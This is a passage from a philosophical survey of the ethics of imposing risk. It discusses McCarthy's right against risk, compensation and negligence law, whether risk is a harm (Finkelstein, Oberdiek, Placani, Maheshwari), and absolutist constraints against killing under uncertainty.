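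McCarthy's proportionality condition answers a question that the legal philosopher Joseph Bowen later raised in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022). Bowen notes that most theories allow defensive harm only in proportion to the harm it averts. If a risk is not itself a harm, there may be no harm to avert when the chamber is empty, and so apparently nothing to justify any force. McCarthy can measure the force against the expected harm, which in the roulette case is a sixth of a death, or about 1,667 units. Breaking the shooter's arm, a harm of 50 units, is easily proportionate. Killing him, a harm of 10,000 units, would fail a strict comparison, but many people would allow it if nothing else could stop him. McCarthy's condition can permit this, because it requires only that the force not be too great.

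Governments may punish people for imposing risks on much the same grounds. But the law usually punishes a successful crime more severely than a failed attempt, even when the difference is luck. McCarthy defends this practice with an argument that parallels one by Lewis. Suppose that the penalty for shooting at someone is 2 years if he survives and 20 if he dies. A person who plays Russian roulette on another person with one bullet in six chambers then faces an expected sentence of 5 years, and a person who uses five bullets faces 17. Luck decides which sentence each of them serves, but everyone who imposes the same risk faces the same expected punishment, and those who impose greater risks face more.

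### Compensation for bare exposure

Compensation looks like the hardest of these subjects for the Risk Thesis. The woman who took her neighbour's drug owes him a replacement because she infringed his right. If every exposure to risk also infringes a right, a driver seems to owe something to everyone he passes safely. Almost nobody believes that, and Thomson took it as a good reason to reject the thesis.

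McCarthy answers by asking what would compensate someone for bearing a risk. Suppose someone exposes you to a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100. He could give you $10 now, which would fully compensate you if you value a gamble the same as its average outcome. Or he could guarantee to pay you $100 if you suffer the loss. With that guarantee, you will be no worse off either way, so he has compensated you for the risk even if he never has to pay.

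McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule requires people who impose a risk to pay everyone exposed to it, while his Natural Lottery Rule requires them to pay only those who suffer the harm. In his view both satisfy the principle that people who infringe rights must compensate the right-holders, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to follow. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires a payment about 10,000 times as often, and people must also find out who was in danger and how great the danger was. The Natural Lottery Rule requires them to know only who injured whom, so McCarthy concludes that it governs most risks. Under this rule, a driver who passes Jones safely pays him nothing, though he still owed Jones a guarantee of compensation for any injury.

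This is an ingenious way to reconcile a right against every risk with ordinary practice. But a guarantee of compensation makes up for a risk only if money can make up for the harm and the person who gave the guarantee can pay. No sum can compensate Jones for his own death, and an uninsured driver with no savings could pay him very little even for a broken leg. McCarthy concedes that people may fail to comply with either rule, and treats this as a reason to prefer whichever is easier to enforce. He does not deal with death separately.

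In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, the Australian philosophers Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta use one of McCarthy's earlier cases to illustrate the difficulty. As they describe it, scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If a court waits until she falls ill, it can't award her enough to make up for the illness. Immediately paying her the amount that would have persuaded her to accept the risk comes closer to compensating her.

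They use the case to show that McCarthy's theory is flexible, since it permits direct payment where a guarantee would fail. But the driver also exposes Jones to a small chance of something that money cannot repair, so by the same argument perhaps the driver should pay him every Sunday after all. Nozick suggested that people could sell their claims in advance, which would let Jones enjoy the money while alive. The guarantee would then work like a direct payment, but only if someone were willing to run a market in such small claims.

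### How well it fits negligence law

In negligence law, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused her harm. The legal philosophers Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein criticised theories that base liability on risk instead, though they were discussing theories similar to McCarthy's, not his own. Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy against both critics but concede that parts of the law fit his theory poorly.

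Perry argued that a risk is not a harm. If negligence law should hold people liable only for harms, it follows that it should not hold them liable for risks alone, though Perry does not draw this conclusion. According to Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, Perry holds that imposing a risk on people can infringe their rights without harming them, because they have an interest in the security of their more basic interests.

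Handfield and Pisciotta reply that McCarthy's theory requires only that exposing someone to a risk wrongs them, even if it does not harm them. They judge the roulette player by evidence-relative risk, so the player commits the same wrong even if the gun was never going to fire. Courts already reason this way, since a defendant is not liable for an unforeseeable accident but may be liable for the same kind of accident once its cause is known.

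Ripstein raised a harder objection, that theories based on risk cannot explain why only careless people are liable, or why damages should equal the victim's loss. The Natural Lottery Rule explains the size of the damages, because the compensation for the risk is a guarantee to make good the whole loss. McCarthy has more trouble explaining why only careless people are liable. A careful driver still imposes some risk, so on McCarthy's view he seems to owe compensation if he hits someone, whereas he would not be liable under negligence law.

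Handfield and Pisciotta suggest defining "imposing a risk" so that nobody counts as doing it unless somebody was careless, which they admit is "something of a legal fiction". Such a standard of care would settle cases like that of a hang-glider who lands in a field where people walk, where it is otherwise unclear whether he imposes the risk on the walkers or they bring it on themselves. But the definition makes McCarthy's theory fit the law better by giving up the claim that every risk infringes a right. A defender of McCarthy would do better to admit that his theory supports something closer to strict liability, under which people pay for the injuries they cause even if they took care.

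The theory also fits badly with the traditional defence of contributory negligence, which denies a claimant any damages if she was at all careless. That defence ignores how much each party added to the danger. Many jurisdictions now reduce her damages in proportion instead, and Handfield and Pisciotta regard the change as an improvement. They concede that courts sometimes ask only whether the defendant followed customary practice, though they suspect courts care about custom because it usually keeps risks down.

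In some cases McCarthy's theory does better than the law's usual approach. Suppose a company carelessly exposes 1,000 people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. About 150 of them will get cancer, 50 because of the chemical, but no patient can show that she is one of the 50. If each has to prove causation, the company may pay nobody. Under another rule McCarthy proposed, the company would pay each of the 150 a third of full compensation, because it contributed a third of the risk. The total would equal full compensation for 50 people.

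In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men shot carelessly in the plaintiff's direction, and nobody could tell which of them had hit him. Ripstein points out that courts in cases like this shift the burden of proof onto the wrongdoers instead of awarding damages for bare exposure to risk. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that he is probably right about current law, and they recommend McCarthy's theory as a standard for reforming it. That position is reasonable, but it means that existing negligence law provides little evidence for the Risk Thesis.

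### What accepting the right involves

The Risk Thesis implies that people constantly infringe one another's rights. A commuter who drives past 500 people on the way to work infringes 500 rights, nearly all of them permissibly. McCarthy suspects that this sounds absurd only because we still half believe that rights are absolute. He also doubts that the thesis would devalue rights, since philosophers can use it to explain our judgements without anyone invoking it in public debate.

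The right's weak protection against small risks is more troubling. People usually think that others may not override a right just for enjoyment, but a morning's pleasure is enough to override Jones's. In such cases the right rules out little more than pointless or badly justified risks. McCarthy would say this is appropriate, since the right grows stronger as the risk grows.

How much protection the right gives at any level of risk depends on what "sufficiently" means in the trade-off rule, which McCarthy leaves to intuition. If the good must be twice the burden, many risks are permissible, and if it must be a hundred times the burden, far fewer are. Steigleder describes the existing attempts to work out rights against risk, including McCarthy's, as only philosophical sketches. Steigleder's own proposal also gives agents a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others, whereas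 McCarthy's theory counts a driver's freedom only as part of the good that his driving does.

The view also has a less obvious drawback. McCarthy thinks that if people had one right against being harmed and another against being put at risk, someone put at risk and then harmed would be owed compensation twice. To avoid this, he denies that people have a separate right against harm. Knowingly harming someone is still forbidden, because it imposes a risk with a probability of one. If the driver has an accident one Sunday and kills Jones, however, he owes compensation under the guarantee but has infringed Jones's right no more seriously than on the Sundays when he drove past without incident.

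That is hard to believe, and McCarthy need not accept it to avoid double payment. When two careless people cause the same injury, the law does not let the victim collect the full amount from both, and Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that one person's payment may discharge the other's duty. A single payment could also discharge two duties that one driver owes to one victim. McCarthy could then keep both the Harm Thesis and the Risk Thesis, and say that the driver infringed a slight right of Jones's every Sunday and a much weightier one on the day he killed Jones.

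## Whether being put at risk is itself a harm, 2003 to 2022

McCarthy protected the sleeper by adding a right against being put at risk. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that exposure to a risk in itself makes a person worse off. If she is right, the Harm Thesis that Thomson accepts already covers the roulette case.

Courts face this question when a patient loses a chance of recovery. Bowen treats *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) as the paradigm case. A boy hurt his hip in a fall, the hospital missed the injury for several days, and he was left with a permanent disability. He would probably have had it anyway, but prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding it. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had more probably than not caused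 the disability. If losing a chance is a harm, the trial judge had a good reason to compensate him. The tort scholar Anthony Sebok writes on Jotwell that a slowly growing number of jurisdictions now allow some damages for a lost chance in medical cases.

### A preference for safety

Most people would rather have a lottery ticket than not, even though it will probably win nothing, and would rather not run a risk of breaking a leg. On Finkelstein's theory, satisfying a preference benefits a person and thwarting one harms him, so the gift of a ticket benefits him before the draw, and an unwanted risk harms him before its outcome is known. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, quotes her view that people "have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", so that anyone who inflicts such a risk lowers the victim's welfare. Finkelstein calls this setback "risk harm" and any resulting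 injury "outcome harm".

On this view, a risk can harm someone who never notices it, because an unfulfilled wish is enough to make a person worse off. If a woman wants a friend to burn her letters and he secretly keeps them, her wish is unfulfilled even though she doesn't know it. The same is true of a sleeping man who wants nobody to endanger him when somebody does. Thomson had denied that a disadvantage is a harm, but she assumed a more ordinary idea of being worse off, on which an unfulfilled wish is not enough.

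Stephen Perry and Oberdiek asked which preferences the theory counts. If it counts people's actual preferences, risk harms only those who mind it, and Perry pointed out that people can prefer almost anything. Oberdiek added that people often want what is bad for them. If the theory instead counts the preferences people would have if they knew all the facts, the risk disappears, because a fully informed sleeper would know that the bullet was not under the hammer.

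Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both points. Someone who likes danger may suffer no harm from it, but anyone who ties welfare to a person's own attitudes should readily accept that. A preference can also be informed even if the person doesn't know how the choice will turn out. Bowen imagines someone who wants a slice of cherry pie but has developed an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. Before eating, a well-informed person knows about the allergy and the 50% chance of a reaction, but not whether one will happen this time. Oberdiek himself allowed that a theory of "sufficiently informed" preferences might preserve some room for risk.

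Bowen has a better objection of his own, which is that people usually want to avoid risk only because they do not want to get hurt. In the same way, Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good even though he got what he wanted. The sleeper did not get hurt, so frustrating his wish for safety did not deprive him of anything he cared about for its own sake.

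A few people may want safety for its own sake, and Bowen concedes that risk might harm them. In that case, the roulette would harm a man who valued safety that way but not a neighbour who didn't. Playing it on the neighbour is just as objectionable, so this kind of harm can't be what makes the roulette wrong.

### What happens when the risk comes true

Treating risk as a harm also creates a problem when harms are added together. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both receive the same shock. If risk is a harm, and a greater risk is a greater harm, the first person has been harmed more in total. Bowen values the shock at 100 units and each risk at its expected harm, which gives totals of 150 and 125. Hardly anyone would accept that the first person was harmed more, and Finkelstein does not. The sum could also be endless, since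 the harm of a broken leg would include the break and every one of the growing risks that led up to it.

Finkelstein answers that the injury, if it happens, absorbs the risk harm, so both victims end up with a harm of 100. Bowen replies that the same shock must then have made one victim worse off by 50 (from 50 to 100) and the other by 75 (from 25 to 100). He also sees no principle that would explain why a risk harm remains only when the injury does not happen.

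One possible explanation of absorption is that risk harms people the way bad news harms investors. If bad news halves the price of a share and the company later fails, the holder loses half on the day of the news and half on the day of the failure. The two losses add up to the original price and no more, so absorption looks natural. But if the company recovers, so does the price, and the holder has lost nothing. By the same reasoning, the sleeper's loss ended when the hammer fell on an empty chamber. The explanation doesn't help in the roulette case, because it also cancels the harm to everyone who escapes.

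Rowe asks when the harm would occur. In his example, Beth builds a lottery machine with twenty balls and connects it to a gun aimed at Adam, who knows nothing about it. The gun fires if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and once a ball has dropped, the outcome is settled. The harm would therefore have to occur while the balls tumble. But suppose a perfect predictor knew that ball 13 would not come out. A guardian who had heard this prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine.

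Finkelstein could reply that a losing lottery ticket is also worth nothing to anyone who knows the result, yet people pay for it before the draw. But they pay only because they don't know the result, so this reply would make the harm depend on what people know, whereas Finkelstein held that it depends on objective chances. Adler (2003) drew a related conclusion about the law in *Risk, Death and Harm*, arguing that imposing a risk, in the sense of a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime if those require harm.

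Perry denies that a risk is a harm, and in a 2007 chapter he also denies that depriving someone of a chance to avoid an injury is a harm. He had earlier distinguished core interests, such as life, health, dignity and freedom of movement, from interests that derive from them. On his view, only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Avoiding injury is a core interest, and the interest in avoiding the risk of injury derives from it. To show that the shooter harmed the sleeper, one would have to identify a core interest that the risk itself set back. Oberdiek thought autonomy was such an interest.

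### Oberdiek's argument from autonomy

Oberdiek's usual example is a drunk driver who gets home safely after narrowly missing someone who noticed nothing. He thinks she could later truthfully tell the driver that he had wronged her. Everyone already agrees that people have rights against injury, fright and disruption, but she suffered none of these, so her complaint cannot rest on them.

Oberdiek also thinks it is not enough to say that the driver was to blame. According to Kenneth Simons's Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* (2017), Oberdiek worries that explaining the wrong by the harm that might have followed confuses whether the agent is culpable with whether the act is wrong. An agent can be culpable even if the act is not wrong. A man who foolishly believed that he could kill strangers by stepping on cracks in the pavement, and stepped on one for fun, would show an appalling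 indifference to life. But no stranger could complain that he had done anything to her, whereas the woman on the pavement can complain about what the driver did.

Oberdiek takes his idea of autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person is autonomous when he can choose his own course in life, which requires an adequate range of acceptable options. If someone digs a trap on a path, walking that way is no longer an acceptable option, even for a person who does not know about the trap and goes another way. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on people likewise takes away acceptable options by making them unsafe.

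Oberdiek had already applied this to a gunshot in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), in a passage that Placani quotes in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017). Someone fires at you without your knowledge, and the bullet just misses your head. Oberdiek writes that "one move to the left would've spelled certain doom". For that moment you had much less freedom to move safely than it seemed, so Oberdiek concludes that you also had less autonomy.

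In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), Oberdiek explained how being put at risk can be a setback even when the victim feels nothing. He argues that a life has a normative side as well as a biological and an experiential one. Rowe compares this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that much of what happens to a person takes place outside his body and mind, as when friends betray him behind his back. Oberdiek counts closing off someone's options as a setback of this kind, a non-material harm that grounds a right against the person who imposed the risk.

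Oberdiek's right is narrower than McCarthy's. He rejects the distinction between infringing a right and violating one, so he holds that people have a right only against impermissible risks, which his contractualist principles are meant to identify. On his view, the Sunday driver who imposes a permissible risk on Jones infringes none of Jones's rights.

### What the sleeper lost

The best support for Oberdiek is an example of John Locke's, which Simons brings into the discussion. A man wakes up in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, and he stays to talk. He does not know that the door is locked. Locke says that he stays willingly but is not free to leave. It seems right that the man lacks something, even though he never tries the door or learns that it is locked.

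Sebok doubts that this helps with roulette. If someone secretly points a revolver at you while you eat dinner, pulls the trigger and gets a click, you have the same options afterwards as before, so Sebok finds it hard to see how the episode reduced your autonomy. But a setback can be temporary. The man in the locked room was unfree while the door was locked, even if someone opened it before he finished his conversation.

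It is harder to say which option the shooter took from the sleeper. The trap closes a path the victim might have taken, and Locke's door closes an exit, but the sleeper was not choosing anything. Bowen considers the reply that a bullet would have ended all the sleeper's future choices, and answers that the shooter only risked ending them. The next morning, the sleeper had as many options as ever. So the roulette risked a great loss of autonomy but did not cause one.

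One could say that the shooter made the option of lying in bed unsafe. This is probably the best reading for Oberdiek, but an example from Simons counts against it. In it, you are sitting in a chair, and someone fires a gun that will kill you only if you keep still, which closes one option. If he instead rigs up a device that will kill you if you move at all, he closes every option except sitting still. If you plan to go on sitting for a while, the gun is clearly worse, although it leaves you far more options.

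Oberdiek might give more weight to the options a person is likely to take. Sitting still would then get nearly all the weight, and the gun would count as worse. But the size of the setback would depend on how likely the person was to die, and considering options would add little to an ordinary measure of expected harm.

Some risks have nothing to do with the victim's choices. Simons imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it may cause fatal bleeding at any time. The risk is the same whatever she does. He also imagines a patient who discovers on his deathbed that a careless surgeon had greatly increased his risk of a heart attack. Smoking and exercise had been more dangerous for him than he thought, but that is hardly what would upset him.

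The account also fails to protect people who cannot make autonomous choices. Placani describes someone who fires at a person in a coma. The shot doesn't close off any choice the patient could have made, yet it seems at least as bad as firing at someone who is awake. Bowen makes the same point about babies and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. A defender could add a separate explanation for these cases, but the roulette seems wrong for the same reason whether the person in the bed is an adult or a baby.

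Another of Oberdiek's ideas fits the sleeper better. The philosopher Rahul Kumar had written that a drunk driver takes other people's lives in his hands. Oberdiek develops this by saying that someone who wrongfully imposes a risk acts as if he had an authority over another person's life that only that person has. The shooter did this when he let a spin of the cylinder decide whether the sleeper would wake up. On this view, the sleeper can complain even if he lost no options. But because the complaint doesn't depend on lost options, it seems to be about how the shooter treated him, and does not show that the treatment left him worse off.

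### Tiny risks and mistaken evidence

Very small risks raise a different difficulty. It would be strange to say that the Sunday driver made Jones's garden an unacceptable place to sit. Even if that option became slightly worse, Jones would have plenty of others, so his range of options would still be adequate. Bowen credits Ben Colburn with the point that taking away an option need not leave a person with too few.

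Defenders of the account might welcome that result. It would mean that the man in Hong Kong loses nothing when the landowner throws his log, as Thomson wanted to say. But it would also imply that the man who pours his chemical into the river sets back nobody's autonomy, since each of the million people downstream bears a risk too small to spoil any option. Bowen suggests that defenders could count every reduction in a person's options as some loss of autonomy. They could then object to pouring the chemical into the river, but only by accepting that each drive past Jones's house harms him a little.

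Oberdiek argues that people must describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to those who bear them. They should rely on the evidence a reasonable person would have, and use the gravest description that fits. He rejects a purely subjective idea of risk, because a person could then make a danger small by ignoring the signs of it. He also rejects a purely objective one, because the frequency of fatal accidents depends on whether one classes a man as an American, a smoker or an actor born in Indiana, and nothing in the facts determines which class to use. On Oberdiek's view, a mine owner should consider the danger to miners, not the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons asks whether the owner must then consider the still higher danger to inattentive miners, and finds no clear answer.

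This is a sensible way to decide what people may do, but Rowe argues that a risk of this kind cannot harm anyone. In his example, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is again on his bench. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, but the cartridge is a blank. On her evidence Adam has a 1 in 6 chance of being shot, but in fact he could safely stay there while she fired at him. Rowe says that the risk exists only in Beth's mind, and a belief in one person's mind cannot remove an option from someone else the way a trap that is really on the path can.

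Rowe slightly misdescribes his target here. A reasonable person's estimate can differ from what Beth believes, and evidence of danger can make an option unacceptable even if it is in fact safe. A careful guide would not lead walkers across a field that an old map marks as mined, even if the army had quietly cleared it years ago. Until someone checks, the walkers do lack an option that they could reasonably take.

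But the walkers lose the field as an option because they, or their guide, have the map, whereas neither Adam nor anyone guiding him has any evidence of danger. If the bench is unacceptable to him, it is only because of what someone else has reason to believe, and it would become acceptable again if Beth noticed the blank. Oberdiek could rely on objective chances instead, and then the trap and the roulette would be alike. Rowe notes that Oberdiek would then face the same questions as Finkelstein about when the harm occurs. Evidence-relative risk therefore seems to be the right basis for judging what Beth did, but not for showing that anything happened to Adam.

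### Dignity

Placani agrees with Oberdiek that imposing a risk can harm someone who knows nothing about it, but thinks he picked the wrong interest. Someone who found out that a stranger had shot at her would be appalled mainly that he had tried to kill her, not that she could not have safely moved to the left. Placani argues that by treating her as a target, the shooter denies that she matters as much as anyone else. This sets back her interest in dignity, which Placani counts among the basic interests a person needs met whatever else she wants from life.

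In one of Placani's cases, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani says the mother is worse off than before, though she may never hear about it. The same holds for the patient in a coma. Placani calls this setback to dignity a "seed-harm", from which an injury may or may not grow. Like Finkelstein, she holds that if the injury occurs, it absorbs the earlier harm.

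Placani limits her argument to people who increase a risk because they want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper for the thrill, hoping the gun won't fire, is closer to Martin than to the daughter with the rifle. Placani says that reckless and careless acts can also damage dignity, but she does not work out when, so her argument does not cover drunk drivers or chemical plants.

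Rowe also raises the blank cartridge case against Placani. Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much when the gun could not have hurt him, so the insult does not depend on any objective risk. At most, Placani has shown that a wrongful act can harm someone who never learns of it. Bowen objects that Placani has the explanation backwards. Endangering someone is disrespectful because one has a duty to that person not to do it, so the disrespect cannot be the reason for the duty.

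Bowen's objection is more damaging for anyone who hopes to derive a right against risk from the Harm Thesis. If the insult harms the sleeper only because the shooter wronged him, we must establish the wrong before we can establish the harm. Placani could answer that aiming to hurt someone is wrong in itself, which would explain the wrong without assuming a right against risk. That answer works for the daughter with the rifle but not for the man who hopes the gun will only click, since he isn't aiming to hurt anyone.

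### Living at someone else's mercy

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two claims people may be making when they say that imposing a risk is wrong because it is harmful. The first is that exposure itself lowers a person's well-being, by thwarting a preference or setting back autonomy. The second is that exposure has harmful effects, such as distress. Maheshwari accepts only the second. A sleeper who never finds out has no complaint on that basis, so if the shooter wronged him, something else must explain why.

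In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) looked to the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it to find what is wrong with imposing it. Their first case is from Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 attacked the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In another case, contractors sent janitors to clean San Francisco offices that people infected with the coronavirus had used. The janitors did not know this, although the company kept its technical and finance staff fully informed.

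Maheshwari and Nyholm explain these complaints with an idea from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary power. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Republicans call this domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people who impose risks dominate others when they can decide, without proper checks, how safe those people will be. They call domination a moral harm, meaning a harm to a person's standing in relation to others rather than a drop in well-being.

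On this view, a victim can have a complaint without ever learning what happened. A slave is unfree even if he has never thought about it, and a friend who holds a revolver to your head while you sleep has your life at his discretion. Babies and patients in a coma are also at other people's mercy, although Maheshwari and Nyholm keep to adults for simplicity. They quote the historian Quentin Skinner as saying that people's awareness of their dependence restricts their freedom. But someone asleep is unaware of being dependent, so the view can explain the sleeper's complaint only if it rests on the dependence itself.

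It is less clear what pulling the trigger adds. A housemate with a gun and a key to the bedroom could have killed the sleeper on any night, and on most nights he did nothing wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm also discuss a robber who creates a brief relationship of domination when he draws his pistol, so perhaps the housemate does the same when he takes aim. But domination does not increase in proportion to the risk. A man who plays Russian roulette on the sleeper with one bullet in a million chambers dominates the sleeper in much the same way as a man who plays with one in six, but the difference in risk surely matters.

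The view also fits risks imposed by employers and technology companies better than risks imposed by strangers. A drunk driver has no standing power over the people he passes, and the police and courts can check him. Maheshwari and Nyholm claim only to explain why imposing a risk is sometimes wrong, but they identify something the other accounts leave out. The residents of Chandler would have had less to complain about if the company had sought their agreement, even if the cars had been just as dangerous.

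### A wrong without a loss

Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all try to explain why risking a death is wrong without relying on the wrong of killing, because nobody died. Maheshwari (2024) later questioned this approach in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, holding that risking an act is wrong, other things being equal, because the act itself is wrong, whether or not it takes place. Most people asked why it was wrong to play roulette on the sleeper would probably say that the shooter could have killed him. The wrong also depends on what might have happened, since risking a death is worse than risking a bruise at the same odds.

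This explanation holds even though the cartridge was blank, because Beth's evidence still gave her a reason not to pull the trigger. It also does not matter whether Adam is awake or ever finds out, since killing him would be wrong in any case.

By itself, this shows only that the shooter acted wrongly, which Thomson never doubted. To show that he also infringed the sleeper's claim, we must add that a person's interest in staying alive can ground a right not to have their life endangered. Maheshwari attributes a view of this kind to McCarthy and Bowen. A right that protects an interest can sometimes be infringed without damaging that interest. A woman's right that nobody read her diary may exist to spare her embarrassment, but a burglar who reads it and forgets every word has still infringed it. The sleeper's right could work in the same way, so we would not need to find something he lost.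 But this would not settle which risks infringe the right, since the man in Hong Kong also has an interest in staying alive.

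## Constraints against killing when the outcome is uncertain, 2006 to 2018

Someone who doubts that there is any right against risk can still ask whether the ordinary constraint against killing covers the roulette case. Thomson said only that the shooter imposed a high risk without good reason, but the shooter also knew that pulling the trigger might kill an innocent man. Most deontologists think that killing an innocent person is ordinarily forbidden. To apply that constraint here, they must explain how it covers an act that only might kill.

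Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) turned the question of how a constraint against killing applies to uncertain outcomes into an objection to absolutism. Absolutism is the view that no amount of good can justify breaking a constraint. An absolutist cannot avoid the question by saying that the constraint covers only acts that turn out to kill. An older example of Jackson's, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which. If B happens to be the cure, prescribing it kills nobody, but Jill would still be badly wrong to prescribe it.

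### Three models

On the zero-tolerance model, the constraint applies to every act that has any chance of killing. On the cut-off model, it applies in full above some probability of killing, such as 5%, and not at all below it. On the weighted model, it always applies but counts for less as the probability falls. The cut-off is a probability, unlike the threshold in threshold deontology, which is an amount of good.

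Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why few people accept zero tolerance, the view that an absolute rule forbids any act with some chance of breaking it. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. Any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making, so an absolute rule against breaking promises would forbid every act. An absolute rule against killing would likewise forbid turning on a stove, since that might kill someone. If the rule applied only to acts that are certain to kill, it would forbid nothing, because even a man who fires a loaded gun at close range can't be quite certain that it will go off.

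An absolutist might instead narrow the constraint to forbid only intended killings. Drivers do not intend to hit anyone, so they could comply without giving up driving. Jackson and Smith object that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Huemer sees a more serious problem, which is that someone may intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he never intended to harm *innocent* people, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone below had been a soldier. Nobody should accept this defence. But if it fails because he had good reason to think the people below were innocent, the absolutist must say how probable their innocence had to be, which means choosing among the same models again.

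### The skier

Jackson and Smith's main example is a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody can be sure whether he is causing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would permit killing a murderer but not someone who poses the threat by accident. Huemer points out that many absolutists, apparently including Nozick, would also permit killing the accidental threat.

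In the roulette case, the sleeper is known to be innocent but might survive, while in the skier case, the skier will certainly die but might not be innocent. Each act has some probability of killing an innocent person, so the same three models apply.

A zero-tolerance constraint would forbid shooting the skier to save the ten people even if there were only one chance in a billion that the skier had lost control. The cut-off model, in which the constraint applies only when the chance of innocence is high enough, looks much more sensible. Suppose the cut-off is 5% and there is a 4% chance that the skier is innocent. The constraint then doesn't apply, and saving ten people is a good enough reason to shoot.

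Now suppose that two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten, and that each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Under the model, shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84%, which is over the cut-off, so shooting both is impermissible.

Huemer formulates the principle that this violates: if it is appropriate to do one thing whether or not you do another, and appropriate to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases in which doing one thing makes the other inappropriate. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both would set it off. The skiers are not such a case, because shooting one changes nothing about the other.

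A defender of the cut-off could say that the first shot makes a moral difference because it uses up most of the risk that the shooter may take. The second group would then die because the shooter had already saved the first. Huemer shows that this reasoning works badly for criminal trials, where the absolute rule is against punishing the innocent. A juror who had once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be about 99% sure in her next trial, since a 4% and a 1% chance of convicting an innocent person combine to 4.96%. Another juror in the same trial, on his first case, would need to be only 95% sure.

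A much stricter standard would not solve the problem for the courts either. If they convicted only when the chance of innocence was below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the cut-off, a million convictions at close to that level would still be expected to include about 50 innocent people, and almost certainly at least one. Applying the cut-off to the whole series of convictions would therefore prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice in a large country.

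### Who could object to the second shot?

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off by asking what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object that there was a 4% chance he was innocent. Nobody can object to the 7.84% chance that at least one of them was innocent, because "one skier or the other" is not a person. If the constraint rests on the objections of individuals, shooting both skiers is as acceptable as shooting each. The same reasoning permits criminal courts, which are almost sure to punish some innocent people but may expose no particular innocent person to more than a small risk of punishment.

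Patrick Hawley published a separate three-page reply, *Moral Absolutism Defended*, in the same 2008 issue of The Journal of Philosophy, so absolutists answered Jackson and Smith twice within two years.

The individualist reply solves the two-skier case only because the risks fall on different people. The conflict would return if several separate acts each had a 4% chance of wrongfully killing the same man. Huemer, who raises this objection, grants that such cases are rarer, but he offers another that is worse for the reply. Suppose the cut-off is 10%. Joe is a soldier in a just war who can end it, saving many times more lives than he takes, in any of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all soldiers.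 Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If only individual objections count, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because no inhabitant of the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of dying.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives an example with only one victim. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but his car contains a virus that will escape if he starts the engine. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune. The virus will pass from host to host until it reaches and kills whoever is not immune, almost certainly within the hour. Each person's chance of being the victim is about 1 in 7 billion. Nobody would consider it unacceptable to impose that risk on a passenger during an ordinary trip, yet the man plainly may not drive.

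Aboodi and colleagues could answer that a near-certain death outweighs a pair of shoes, with or without a constraint. But suppose the driver needs to make the trip to save two people. Weighing one death against two lives would permit the drive, even though a constraint against killing is meant to rule out such trades. McCarthy's river example raises the same problem for a right that covers only high risks. As Tenenbaum observes, if the virus kills, it will kill a particular person who had a claim not to be killed, and the driver could foresee this.

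### The price of infinite weight

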